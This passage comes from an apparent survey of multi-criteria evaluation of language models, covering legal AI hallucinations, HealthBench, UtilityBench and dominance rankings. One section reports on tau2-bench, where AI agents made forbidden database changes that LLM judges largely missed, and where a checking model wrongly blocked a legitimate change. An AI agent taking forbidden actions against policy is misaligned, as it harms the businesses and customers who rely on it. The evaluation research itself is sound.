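| Rubric with fixed weights on qualities | 0.70 | 0.82 |
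| Satisfaction per person, judge's weights | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Satisfaction per person, DecompR's weights | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Satisfaction per person, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With eight travellers, DecompR's weights reduced the variance by 22%, from 0.96 to 0.75, but equal weights did at least as well. With five travellers, DecompR's weights made no difference, and with two the variance was slightly higher. The reason to prefer them would therefore have to be fairness, not stability. Since drift explained only about 5% of the variance, much of the 22% reduction probably came from spreading weight more evenly, which averages out errors in the satisfaction estimates.

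Zheng and colleagues also used each scoring method to train a language model with GRPO, and tested the resulting models on 650 new travel requests. Only DecompR improved both group utility and fairness. It raised the group utility score from 6.17 to 7.07 and the fairness score from 48.1 to 49.8. Training on one overall score raised group utility to 6.50 but lowered fairness to 46.4.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that fixed weights caused the improvement. DecompR also used separate evaluations, automatic checks and extra weight for people who were hard to please, and the researchers didn't train a model with equal weights for comparison. Their claim that DecompR's advantage grows with difficulty is true of fairness but not of group utility, where its gain over the single overall score was about 11% on easy requests and 6% on hard ones.

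The evidence covers only travel planning, and the researchers measured weight drift in only one judge. They also assumed that people would score all the rewordings the same, and reported no test of this with human raters. DeepSeek wrote some of the rewordings and was also one of the judges. The mathematical point about unequal satisfaction applies to any group, but the size of the effect could be quite different for medical answers or other judges.

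### Three explanations for one verdict

Suppose an LLM judge scores the painkiller answers for the clinician and the patient together, and scores A higher. With the values from the first section, A wins only if the clinician has more than two thirds of the weight. The judge may have given the clinician that much weight. But it may instead have weighted the two people equally and overestimated how much the patient cares about completeness, or it may have missed an error in A because A sounds authoritative.

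The hospital can't tell from the verdict alone which explanation applies, but it can test each one. It can reword A more cautiously without changing its claims, ask for separate comparisons on completeness and harm avoidance, and collect a value for each person before applying weights it chose in advance. Separate scores won't remove the effect of tone, though. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked factual errors separately from overall quality and still missed most of the errors in the authoritative answers.

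## Benchmarks that score each quality separately

Keeping five scores for every answer is useful only if answers that are better on one quality are sometimes worse on another. If better answers were better on every quality, stakeholders with different weights would still choose the same answer, and a single score would lose little. Benchmarks that score several qualities separately can test whether these trade-offs occur, as long as their designers publish the separate scores.

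### Correctness and grounding in legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three research tools for American lawyers: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. All three search a database of legal documents and pass the results to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. LexisNexis had advertised its linked citations as "100% hallucination-free". The study later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025).

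The team asked each tool the same 202 questions and registered the list in advance, so that nobody could choose questions based on the tools' mistakes. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 covered simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise.

Markers with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. An answer was correct if it was true and relevant, even if it covered only part of the question, and incorrect if it contained any false statement. The markers then checked the citations in correct answers. An answer was grounded if valid sources supported its main claims, ungrounded if those claims had no citations, and misgrounded if the cited sources didn't support them. For example, an answer would be misgrounded if it correctly stated that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage but cited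 *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

Magesh and colleagues then merged these labels into three outcomes. Accurate answers were correct and grounded. Incomplete answers were refusals or had no citations for their main claims. Hallucinated answers were incorrect or misgrounded.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
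| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 18% | 175 |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about equally often, but Lexis+ AI gave more than three times as many accurate answers. Avoiding false answers is therefore different from giving useful ones, and a leaderboard that published only hallucination rates would rank the two tools about equally. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, so it often could not give a complete answer. When incomplete answers are excluded, about 47% of its answers were hallucinated, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI.

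The results are less informative about correctness and grounding. The hallucination rate combines false answers with true ones that cite the wrong source, so it can't show how often a correct answer had a bad citation. The markers also didn't grade the grounding of incorrect answers, so the results don't identify those that faithfully summarize outdated sources. In an early trial, Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws as current law and linked to a real case that discusses it, although the Supreme Court had abandoned the standard in 2022. The answer could pass Rashkin and colleagues' test of grounding because it follows its source, but Magesh and colleagues require the source to state the law that applies, so their definition of grounding includes some correctness.

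Many errors damaged both correctness and grounding. Westlaw's tool, for example, cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. U.S.* for the opposite of what the court had decided, so the claim was false and the citation didn't support it. The study shows that an answer can have one of these qualities without the other, but not how often this happens.

The marking rule also favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 3% chance of being false, an answer with five claims has a 14% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with ten has a 26% chance. A partial answer can still count as correct, so it is not penalised for leaving things out. Magesh and colleagues suggest that length partly explains Westlaw's higher hallucination rate.

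The markers were fairly consistent. A fourth marker, who hadn't discussed the task with the other three, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed on 85% of the outcomes. But the team chose many of the questions to expose known weaknesses, so lawyers may see different error rates in everyday work.

The products have also changed since the tests in spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon afterwards. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on a legal research website, reports that LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw released CoCounsel in August 2025. Thomson Reuters disputed the study's results, citing lower rates from its own internal tests. In April 2026 a US appeals court criticised a lawyer whose brief, prepared with CoCounsel, cited real cases but contained false quotations. This single case shows that grounding errors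 can still reach a court, but not how common they are.

### How HealthBench adds up points

*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, scores answers in 5,000 conversations about health. A group of 262 physicians wrote the criteria, which are specific to each conversation and number 48,562 in total. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Positive criteria describe things a good answer should do, and negative ones describe mistakes. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

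score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points available.

An answer can score below zero if its mistakes outweigh its merits. The benchmark averages the scores over all conversations and sets the average to zero if it is negative.

Each criterion also belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following. Applying the same formula to the criteria on one axis gives a score for that axis, so two models with the same overall score can have different axis scores. Grounding, harm avoidance and economy have no axes of their own. A harmful statement lowers the score on whichever axis its criterion belongs to.

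The invented rubric below applies this method to the painkiller question, in which a user who takes lisinopril asks about ibuprofen. Answer D is thorough but contains one dangerous piece of advice, while Answer E is safe but incomplete.

| Criterion | Axis | Points | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys when taken with lisinopril | Accuracy | +8 | Met | Met |
| Asks what other medicines the user takes | Context awareness | +7 | Met | Met |
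| Warns about adding a diuretic | Completeness | +6 | Met | Not met |
| Explains when to contact a doctor | Completeness | +4 | Met | Not met |
| Uses plain language | Communication quality | +5 | Met | Met |
| Tells the user to stop taking lisinopril in order to take ibuprofen | Accuracy | −9 | Met | Not met |

The positive points add up to 30. D earns all of them but loses 9, so its score is 21/30, or 70%. E earns 20 points, or 67%. D scores higher despite advising the patient to stop her blood-pressure treatment, because its 10 extra points for completeness exceed the 9-point penalty. Even the maximum penalty of 10 points would only produce a tie.

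D's axis scores are 100% for completeness and (8 − 9)/8, or about −13%, for accuracy. E gets 0% for completeness and 100% for accuracy. A patient who saw only the totals would choose D, but would probably choose E after seeing the axis scores.

The penalty also depends on how many other criteria the physicians wrote. In this rubric, the dangerous advice lowers the score by 30 percentage points. If the rubric had 60 positive points, the same advice would lower it by only 15, although the patient would be in just as much danger. Longer answers also have an advantage, because they have more chances to meet positive criteria. The legal study's rule puts longer answers at a disadvantage, because one false statement makes the whole answer incorrect.

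### What a veto changes

A veto rule would stop good qualities from making up for a serious error. For example, the hospital could score an answer zero if it meets any criterion worth −8 or less. D would then score 0% and E would win with 67%. The telephone triage service's minimum standards are the same kind of rule, but they apply to whole qualities instead of specific mistakes.

Vetoes make the judge's errors more damaging. Suppose a rubric has five criteria that trigger a veto, and the judge wrongly marks each one as met in 2% of safe answers. If these errors are independent, about 10% of safe answers will get zero. Under the ordinary sum, the same errors would usually remove only part of each affected answer's score.

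A score of zero may also be too high for dangerous advice, since an empty answer gets zero too. A hospital that considers dangerous advice worse than no answer would need to give it a negative score. As with the minimum of the five scores, the hospital should apply the veto to each answer before averaging. A simple alternative is to publish the average score alongside the share of answers with a serious error, so that each buyer can decide what share to accept.

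### When AI agents act on a customer's request

Scoring is harder when an AI system can take actions as well as write answers. In tau2-bench, an AI agent talks to a simulated airline or shop customer and can read and change the company's database. A written policy sets out what the agent may do. If a customer asks to cancel a flight that the policy doesn't allow her to cancel, the agent should refuse. An agent that cancels the flight anyway may still have a polite and apparently successful conversation.

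*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) recorded 2,160 such conversations and compared four ways of scoring them. The first is the benchmark's own score, which compares the final database and the agent's actions with a stored solution. The second uses an LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which reads the conversation and a log of the agent's actions. The third also gives this judge the policy. The fourth is an action check, which tests only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one.

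Two people independently judged a sample of 120 conversations on three questions and then settled their disagreements. Task correctness is whether the agent handled the request properly, which may mean refusing it. Policy compliance is whether the agent followed the policy, judged by the final state. Commitment correctness is whether the agent was right to change the database or leave it alone.

These human labels give direct evidence on whether conversations that succeed on one quality also succeed on the others. The agent succeeded on task correctness in 68 conversations, on policy compliance in 83 and on commitment correctness in 67. It succeeded on all three in 55, compared with about 26 expected if the qualities were unrelated and 67 if they overlapped as much as possible. So the qualities were closely related, but at least 13 of the 68 conversations with correctly handled tasks failed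 on another quality, as did at least 28 of the 83 that complied with the policy. Im chose the sample partly according to how the automatic methods disagreed, so the proportions could be different across all 2,160 conversations.

The automatic methods differed more. The table shows how often each agreed with the human labels, with the sample adjusted to represent all the conversations. The last row shows how often a rule that passes every conversation would agree with those labels.

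| Method | Task correctness | Policy compliance | Commitment correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own score | 82% | 65% | 76% |
| LLM judge | 58% | 67% | 58% |
| LLM judge with the policy | 62% | 67% | 60% |
| Action check | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Pass everything | 57% | 69% | 56% |

The LLM judge was hardly better than passing every conversation. It gave the same verdict twice for 98.2% of conversations, but agreed with the benchmark's own score on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that failed the benchmark. Running the judge again would therefore give a developer false confidence in its verdicts.

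No method beat the simple rule on policy compliance, though the human labels are least reliable there. The two annotators agreed on 74% of cases after clarifying their criteria, and much of this agreement could have come from chance. The annotators were Im and a colleague, so an independent team might interpret the policy differently.

### Forbidden actions that judges missed

In 11 of the 120 conversations, the human labels confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. The LLM judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. It still passed 10 when Im gave it the full conversation.

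The action check caught all 11 cases, but Im counted a case only if the task called for no change and the agent made one, which is exactly what the action check detects. A fairer test uses all 53 conversations with a wrong commitment decision. The benchmark's own score caught 40 of them, the action check 24 and the judge 8. The action check missed 25 cases in which a change was needed but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

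A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better. Without the policy, it caught 34 of the 53 wrong decisions but passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. With the policy, it caught 51 of the 53 wrong decisions and all 11 forbidden changes, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people had judged correct on all three questions. The policy made it stricter but no better at telling good conversations from bad ones. No judge was significantly better than the action check on task or commitment correctness.

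The comparison isn't quite equal, because the action check uses advance information about whether a change is needed. A company would have to supply this information for each kind of request. All the judges were OpenAI models, so models from other companies might make different errors.

In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored groundedness, relevance and completeness separately and treated a judge's reliability as specific to each. For each quality, they trained a small model to predict when each of ten LLM judges would agree with people, then averaged the scores of the judges with the highest predicted reliability. They report that these averages correlated better with human ratings than any single judge or fixed panel did. A hospital would still need human ratings from its own setting to train such a system.

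Im also tested a form of veto on actions. Without safeguards, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of conversations, and the safeguards didn't significantly reduce that rate. The strictest safeguard had another model check each proposed change, ask the agent to correct it up to twice, and block it if it still failed. In one shop conversation, the checking model repeatedly rejected and finally blocked a legitimate change because it couldn't confirm the order's status. The status appeared 950 characters into a record, and the checking model had received only the first 800.

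### The case for a general factor

The best reason to doubt that separate scores matter is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews earlier work on this pattern. In a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, the average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a single factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in results. If one general ability explains most differences between models, a buyer might need only one score.

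Researchers look for such abilities with a latent factor model:

x = Lf + e.

Here x is a list of a model's test scores and f is a shorter list of its hidden, or latent, abilities. The loadings in L describe how strongly each test score depends on each ability. The error e includes random error and anything specific to one test, such as confusing instructions. The latent abilities belong to the model and are separate from latent utility.

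Nobody observes f, so the analyst works from the correlations between tests. Suppose standardized scores on three tests have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. If a single ability f explains these correlations, each one must be the product of the two tests' loadings on f. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 fit, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The ability explains 0.9², or 81%, of the variance on the first test, and the other 19% is error or specific to that test.

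With more tests, an exact fit is rarely possible, so software finds the loadings and error sizes that make the observed scores most probable. To choose the number of factors, analysts can keep only those that explain more variation than factors found in random data of the same size.

### What the factors depend on

Kearns applied this method to 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language questions. Correlations between tasks averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. With ordinary scores, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared.

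Kearns suspected that this factor mainly reflected model size, because larger models tend to score higher on everything. The thesis therefore proposes a "structured capabilities" model, in which size influences several hidden abilities, which in turn influence the scores. The thesis also transforms the scores to stretch differences near the top and bottom of the scale. After this kind of transformation, an improvement from 95% to 99% counts about ten times as much as one from 50% to 54%.

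In the new model, two large factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41% and 36% of the shared variation. But the transformation had already split the dominant factor before Kearns added size to the model. At that stage, the two largest factors explained 41% and 37%. The large factors also still correlated with size in the new model. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the apparent dominance of one ability depends on how an analyst scales the scores than that accounting for size helps.

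The new model also predicted scores on unseen tasks with a lower average error than an existing method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Interpreting the factors, like interpreting the learned features in reward models, requires further evidence, so finding two large factors doesn't prove that models have two distinct abilities.

The tasks were still correlated after Kearns removed the effect of size from each one, with the average correlation falling only from 0.64 to 0.48. A single number will often be enough to choose between a very weak model and a very strong one, because the strong model is probably better at nearly everything.

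### Why models and answers need separate tests

Even when scores on two tasks are highly correlated, the tasks can rank many pairs of models differently. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.64 means that about 27% of pairs will be in opposite orders on the two tasks. At 0.93, the highest correlation in Kearns's data, about 11% still will be. Most of these pairs are models with similar scores, which are the ones a buyer finds hard to choose between.

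The 19 tasks also measure only one of the five qualities, correctness, by checking whether a model picks the right option in a multiple-choice question. High correlations between the tasks suggest that models that are correct more often in one subject tend to be correct more often in others. The correlations can't show whether correct answers are also well grounded, complete, safe or cheap.

Even if the tests covered all five qualities, correlations across models would still describe differences between models, but a stakeholder often has to choose between two answers from the same model. Suppose three models each write a short answer and a long answer to one question.

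| Model | Answer | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Short | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Weak | Long | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Medium | Short | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Medium | Long | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Strong | Short | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Strong | Long | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The models' average scores for correctness and completeness have a correlation of 1, so one factor explains every difference between the models. Across the six individual answers, the correlation is still 0.83. Yet each model's short answer is more correct and its long answer is more complete. A patient or clinician could use a general ability score to correctly pick the strong model, but not to choose between that model's two answers.

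A hospital that has kept its quality vectors can check its own data for this pattern. For each question, it can subtract the candidate answers' average correctness and completeness from each answer's scores, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of differences. If it does this separately for each model in the table, the correlation is −1.

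## Model rankings recomputed under different values

When a benchmark publishes separate scores, anyone can apply a different value function to them and check whether another model comes first. Any change in the ranking then comes only from the values.

### The leaderboard as a customer

*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) treats a leaderboard as a customer for language models, with its own utility function, to compare its preferences with those of the engineers who use the models. A typical leaderboard of the time ranked models by accuracy, so its utility depended only on rank. Engineers also care about a model's size, speed and energy use.

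In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's example, a simple baseline is 78% accurate, an older neural network 81% and the best model 92%. A small model with 85% accuracy might suit an engineer with limited hardware, but the leaderboard gives developers no reason to build one. Ranking by accuracy also ignores computation, so a model too large for most people to run can still come first. They wanted leaderboards to publish models' size and computing requirements, and to let users set their own weights or filter out models that miss a minimum standard. Their opinion paper didn't measure how much rankings would change.

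### Converting gigabytes into accuracy

Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) built such a leaderboard, *Dynaboard*, at Facebook AI. They ran every model on the same hardware and measured its accuracy, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. To measure fairness, they swapped names or gendered words and checked whether the model's predictions stayed the same. To measure robustness, they did the same with typing errors and small changes of wording.

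Gigabytes and percentage points can't be added directly, so the team estimated an exchange rate for each metric. The method sorts models by accuracy, takes each neighbouring pair, and divides the difference in the metric by the difference in accuracy, ignoring its sign. The average over all pairs is the exchange rate, and

Dynascore = sum of (weight × metric / exchange rate).

By default, accuracy gets half the weight and the other four metrics share the rest equally.

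On a sentiment classification task, the most accurate model, DeBERTa, scored 76.07% and left 11.20 of 16 gigabytes of memory free. The next, RoBERTa, scored 73.74% and left 11.86 gigabytes free. RoBERTa therefore left 0.66 gigabytes more free but scored 2.33 points lower, a rate of 0.28 gigabytes per point of accuracy. The average rate over all six pairs is about 2.4 gigabytes per point, so DeBERTa's 11.20 free gigabytes are worth about 4.6 points before weighting.

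The average depends heavily on one pair. RoBERTa and T5, a model that uses a lot of memory, differ by only 0.54 points of accuracy but by 4.92 gigabytes, a rate of 9.1 gigabytes per point. Removing T5 from the leaderboard would lower the average to about 0.7 gigabytes per point, and every gigabyte saved would then count for more than three times as many points, although no user's preferences had changed. The rates reflect the models that developers happened to build, and Ma and colleagues present them only as a starting point for users to adjust.

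The default ranking also places a baseline that always predicts the most common label above FastText, a small and fast classifier. The baseline had a Dynascore of 57.94 and FastText had 57.39, although the baseline was right 36% of the time and FastText 53%. The baseline ignores its input, so changing names or spelling can't alter its predictions, and it gets perfect scores for fairness and robustness.

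When Ma and colleagues gave more weight to speed and memory in a demonstration, FastText rose from last place to third, replacing T5. DeBERTa stayed first, 0.30 points ahead of RoBERTa and 0.56 ahead of FastText.

Both works predate the wide use of chatbots, but newer benchmarks can still omit cost. HealthBench has no axis for economy, and UtilityBench penalizes mistakes but not computation.

### From accuracy to the price of an error

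Accuracy also treats a wrong answer as no worse than a refusal, since both score 0 while a right answer scores 1. A model with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 on average by guessing and 0 by refusing. Kalai and co-authors argued in *Nature* in 2026 that this kind of scoring encourages models to hallucinate.

A penalty for wrong answers would discourage guessing, but a mistake in an algebra exercise does less damage than a mistake in a drug dose. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, therefore give each question its own penalty. A response has one of four values:

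- +1 for a correct answer
- +1 for refusing a question that has no supportable answer
- −L for a wrong or unsupported answer, where L depends on the question
- −C for refusing a question that the model could have answered

The benchmark has 15,000 questions. Half are answerable and come from 17 existing datasets, covering subjects such as medicine, law and coding. The other half come from AbstentionBench, a collection of questions with missing information, false premises or similar faults. A response that asks for the missing information or corrects the premise counts as a refusal.

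C is the utility lost by sending a user elsewhere for help, and is 2 in the main results. Lei and colleagues justify using the same C for every question by imagining a support desk that can handle only a limited number of needless refusals. C is then the gain in total utility from letting the desk handle one more.

### How judges priced the errors

Lei and colleagues set L using best–worst scaling, a survey method in which judges pick the two extremes from a short list. For each of 18,750 sets of four questions, LLM judges chose the question where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least, assuming an ordinary adult relied on the answer. Two models judged each set, and others joined if those two disagreed.

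A Bradley–Terry model then turned these choices into a severity score η for each question, and the researchers converted the score into a cost:

L = 2 × exp(η − median η).

The median cost is therefore 2. Lei and colleagues chose this figure partly because studies of monetary choices find that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. The costs range from 0.07 to 104.7, with a mean of 5.12.

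The order of these penalties is more trustworthy than their size, because differences between Bradley–Terry scores also reflect how consistently the judges chose. If the judges had been twice as consistent, every difference in η would double. An error with a penalty of 10 would then have a penalty of 50, even though it would be no more harmful.

As a check, 25 postgraduate students judged 1,500 of the questions in the same way, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the models'. This is reasonable evidence that people and models broadly agree about which errors are worse, but a correlation between rankings can't show whether one error is five times as bad as another.

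### When a model should answer

Suppose a question is answerable and a model's answer has probability p of being correct. Answering has an expected value of p − (1 − p)L, and refusing has a value of −C. Answering is at least as good when

p − (1 − p)L ≥ −C,

which rearranges to

p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L).

| Cost of an error, L | Probability needed to answer when C = 2 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 |
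| 10 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.94 |

When an error costs no more than a needless refusal, the model should always answer, however unsure it is. The median cost equals C, so this applies to about half of the benchmark's costs. Setting both L and C to zero gives the accuracy rule, under which guessing never lowers the score.

The rule assumes that the question is certain to be answerable. If there is a 10% chance that it isn't, the expected score for refusing rises, because refusing might score 1 instead of −2. If an error scores −10, the probability of being right that would justify answering then rises from 0.73 to 0.75. If there is a 50% chance that the question is unanswerable, the required probability is 0.86, but the model can be right with a probability of at most 0.5, so it should refuse.

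### The most accurate model came fourteenth

Lei and colleagues tested 20 models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 74.97% of the answerable questions correctly, the highest share of any model, while Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 61.72%. But on UtilityAUC, the benchmark's main measure, Gemini ranked first with 0.8232 and Sol ranked fourteenth with 0.7298.

To compute UtilityAUC, the evaluator sorts a model's responses by the model's confidence, keeps the most confident ones and replaces the rest with refusals. The evaluator repeats this for every possible cut-off, plots the average utility at each one, and rescales the area under the curve so that the worst possible system gets 0 and the best gets 1. For the main results, the researchers had no confidence scores and treated all of a model's answers as equally confident.

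The published rates are enough to work out how often each of the four outcomes occurred.

| Share of all questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 37.5% | 30.9% |
| Justified refusal | 31.2% | 45.9% |
| Wrong or unsupported answer | 30.0% | 11.9% |
| Needless refusal | 1.3% | 11.4% |

One question is about the best treatment for a 51-year-old woman with tremors in both hands, with no diagnosis given. Sol chose propranolol, for a loss of 14.56, and Gemini declined to answer. Gemini also declined to explain when evidence counts as hearsay, a standard legal definition that Sol gave correctly.

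More reasoning didn't reliably help. Lei and colleagues tested four models with thinking mode switched on, which makes a model work through a problem before it replies. All four answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but also answered more questions they should have refused.

| Model | Answerable accuracy, off → on | UtilityAUC, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (high setting) | 61.3% → 76.6% | 0.699 → 0.732 |
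| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57.8% → 75.9% | 0.727 → 0.729 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 67.8% → 75.1% | 0.768 → 0.767 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5% → 73.7% | 0.748 → 0.691 |

Prompt wording mattered more. Every model in the main comparison was instructed to answer only if it had enough information and was confident. Adding this instruction raised UtilityAUC by 0.07 to 0.13 in the four models tested with and without it. The gap between Gemini and Sol is 0.09, so a different instruction could plausibly change the ranking.

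### What the reversal depends on

Gemini ranks ahead of Sol even without penalties for individual errors. If every correct answer and every justified refusal counts as a success, Gemini succeeds on 76.8% of questions and Sol on 68.7%. This ranking depends on the choice to make half of the questions call for refusal.

A rough calculation shows how the ranking depends on the share of questions that call for refusal. Suppose every error carries a penalty of 5.12, the benchmark's mean, and every needless refusal a penalty of 2. Gemini then averages −0.07 per question on the full benchmark and Sol −0.87. On the answerable half, Sol leads, with −0.45 to Gemini's −0.63. The two models tie when about 9% of questions call for refusal. A hospital whose patients nearly always supply enough information might therefore prefer Sol, while one whose patients often leave out their other medicines might prefer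 Gemini. The calculation ignores differences in which errors each model makes, and Lei and colleagues found that Gemini's caution was most valuable in subjects where errors carry larger penalties.

The mix of questions also inflates the score of a system that refuses everything. Such a system would earn 1 on half of the questions and lose 2 on the other half, an average of −0.5 at every cut-off. The worst possible system scores far lower, so with the published median and mean costs, rescaling gives the system that refuses everything a UtilityAUC of at least 0.70. This useless system would therefore score higher than at least three of the 20 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

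Each cost also applies to only one stakeholder, the ordinary adult who believes the answer. A pharmacist who checks every dose would lose less from a wrong answer about ibuprofen, and a patient with kidney disease could lose more. C varies too, since a needless refusal does little harm when a pharmacy is open next door and much more at three in the morning. Lei and colleagues tested other values of C and found that the ranking was fairly stable from 0.5 to 4 and changed more at 8 and above. They didn't recompute the ranking with costs for other kinds of users.

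The result is again a single number, so readers can't tell from Sol's 0.7298 whether it answers too freely or refuses too often. Recomputing the ranking for a different mix of questions requires the separate rates.

### Drawing the weights at random

*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) draws thousands of sets of weights at random instead of choosing one. For each set, the method calculates every model's weighted sum and records the winner. A model's final score is its share of wins. The sets come from a Dirichlet distribution, which makes the weights in each set add up to 1. A user can make every set equally likely, or favour sets that put more weight on, say, privacy.

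If we drew lists of weights at random, with every list equally likely, B would rank first among the three painkiller answers in about 80% of draws and A in about 20%. C would never rank first, because no list of weights gives it the highest weighted sum.

Steinle applied the method to two sets of published scores for older language models. TrustLLM covers 21 models and six qualities, including truthfulness, safety and privacy. DecodingTrust covers eight models and eight qualities.

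| Preferences | TrustLLM winner | DecodingTrust winner |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | GPT-4, 45% of draws | Llama 2, 56% |
| Focus on robustness | GPT-4, 94% | GPT-4, 81% |
| Focus on privacy | Llama 2, 88% | Llama 2, 92% |
| Focus on fairness | Open Assistant, 74% | Llama 2, 94% |

The top-ranked model changed with the user's priorities. The two benchmarks ranked the same model first on robustness, and they also matched on privacy. The neutral result is more informative than a simple average, because GPT-4's 45% means that some other model ranked first under most sets of weights.

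The share of draws a model wins is not the share of users who would prefer it, because nobody has shown that real people's weights are spread evenly over all the possibilities. An evaluator could instead draw from weights estimated in a conjoint survey. Narrow wins also count as much as wide ones. For example, GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5 by only 71.9 to 71.8 when each of DecodingTrust's three robustness scores gets 20% of the weight and each of the others gets 8%. Similar models can also take wins from each other, and Steinle suggests that GPT-3.5 may have reduced GPT-4's share of wins in this way.

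Counting only wins can hide a good all-round model. Each quality in TrustLLM combines several smaller scores. Steinle first sampled weights for these smaller scores, then used each model's share of wins as its score for the quality. When Steinle averaged the smaller scores instead, Baidu's Ernie ranked second of the 21 models, and it would have ranked first for a user who cared equally about safety and privacy and about nothing else. With sampled weights and neutral preferences, Ernie won 0.0% of draws, because a close second on a smaller score added nothing to its share of wins.

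Steinle also compares the method with Pareto dominance, which left 11 of the 21 TrustLLM models and seven of the eight DecodingTrust models undominated. Only five of those 11 and four of those seven ever won a draw, even with up to 100 million draws. Steinle concludes that the others would hardly ever be any user's best choice, but this holds only for users whose values are weighted sums. Steinle also claims that every undominated model would win at least once given enough draws. This is wrong for weighted sums, because C is undominated but can never win.

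### Ranking only where every utility agrees

Generalised stochastic dominance is more cautious. One system dominates another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function consistent with what the scores mean. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok used this unanimity rule for a person with incomplete preferences, and here it is applied to everyone who might use a leaderboard.

Star ratings are the simplest case. Four stars are better than three, but the ratings don't measure by how much, so any utility that rises with the number of stars is admissible. One system then dominates another if, at every star level, its share of answers rated at that level or higher is at least as large as the other's.

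| System | 2 stars or more | 3 or more | 4 or more | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Y | 90% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Z | 100% | 50% | 45% | 40% |

In this invented example, X dominates Y, so nobody who prefers more stars should choose Y. X and Z are incomparable. X has the higher average, 3.5 stars to 3.35, but someone who values only outstanding answers would choose Z. Choosing between them by average means treating every extra star as worth the same.

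*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to several measures at once. An admissible utility must never fall when every measure stays the same or improves. If differences on one measure are meaningful, equal gains on it must also add the same utility while the other measures stay fixed. This condition excludes some utilities, so more systems can be ranked, but it also rules out diminishing returns on that measure.

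The researchers took 50 prompts from Wikipedia and Wikinews and compared six continuations of each. A person wrote one, and the language model Qwen 2.5 7B wrote the other five, each with a different rule for picking the next word. Two of the researchers rated all 300 continuations from 1 to 5 without knowing where they came from. The third measure was Q*Text, an automatic score for how predictable, varied and coherent a text is.

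They then tested whether the human texts were among the options that no other option strictly dominates. The tests against all five machine methods were significant at the 5% level, which is evidence that human writing remains the best choice under at least some admissible values. This doesn't show that people wrote better than any of the five methods overall. The result is also fragile, because it would no longer be significant if more than one of the 50 prompts came from a different population than the rest.

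The method still depends on some choice of weights, because Q*Text already merges three measures with a fixed formula. A user who cares mainly about variety can't undo that. Keeping the three measures separate would accommodate more users' values, but it would probably leave more systems incomparable.

Other researchers have used dominance to compare models on several metrics at once. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) ranks classifiers across 16 datasets by accuracy and two other criteria. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (2024) develops a statistical test for comparing language models this way.

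### Users who want one answer

A buyer who has to pick one model can reasonably object that a list of incomparable models doesn't help her. Steinle makes this objection to Pareto dominance. Facebook AI's *Dynaboard* announcement also called for a single score, but its reason was that a static leaderboard can't approximate researchers' preferences, which often involve weighing requirements such as computing power and memory.

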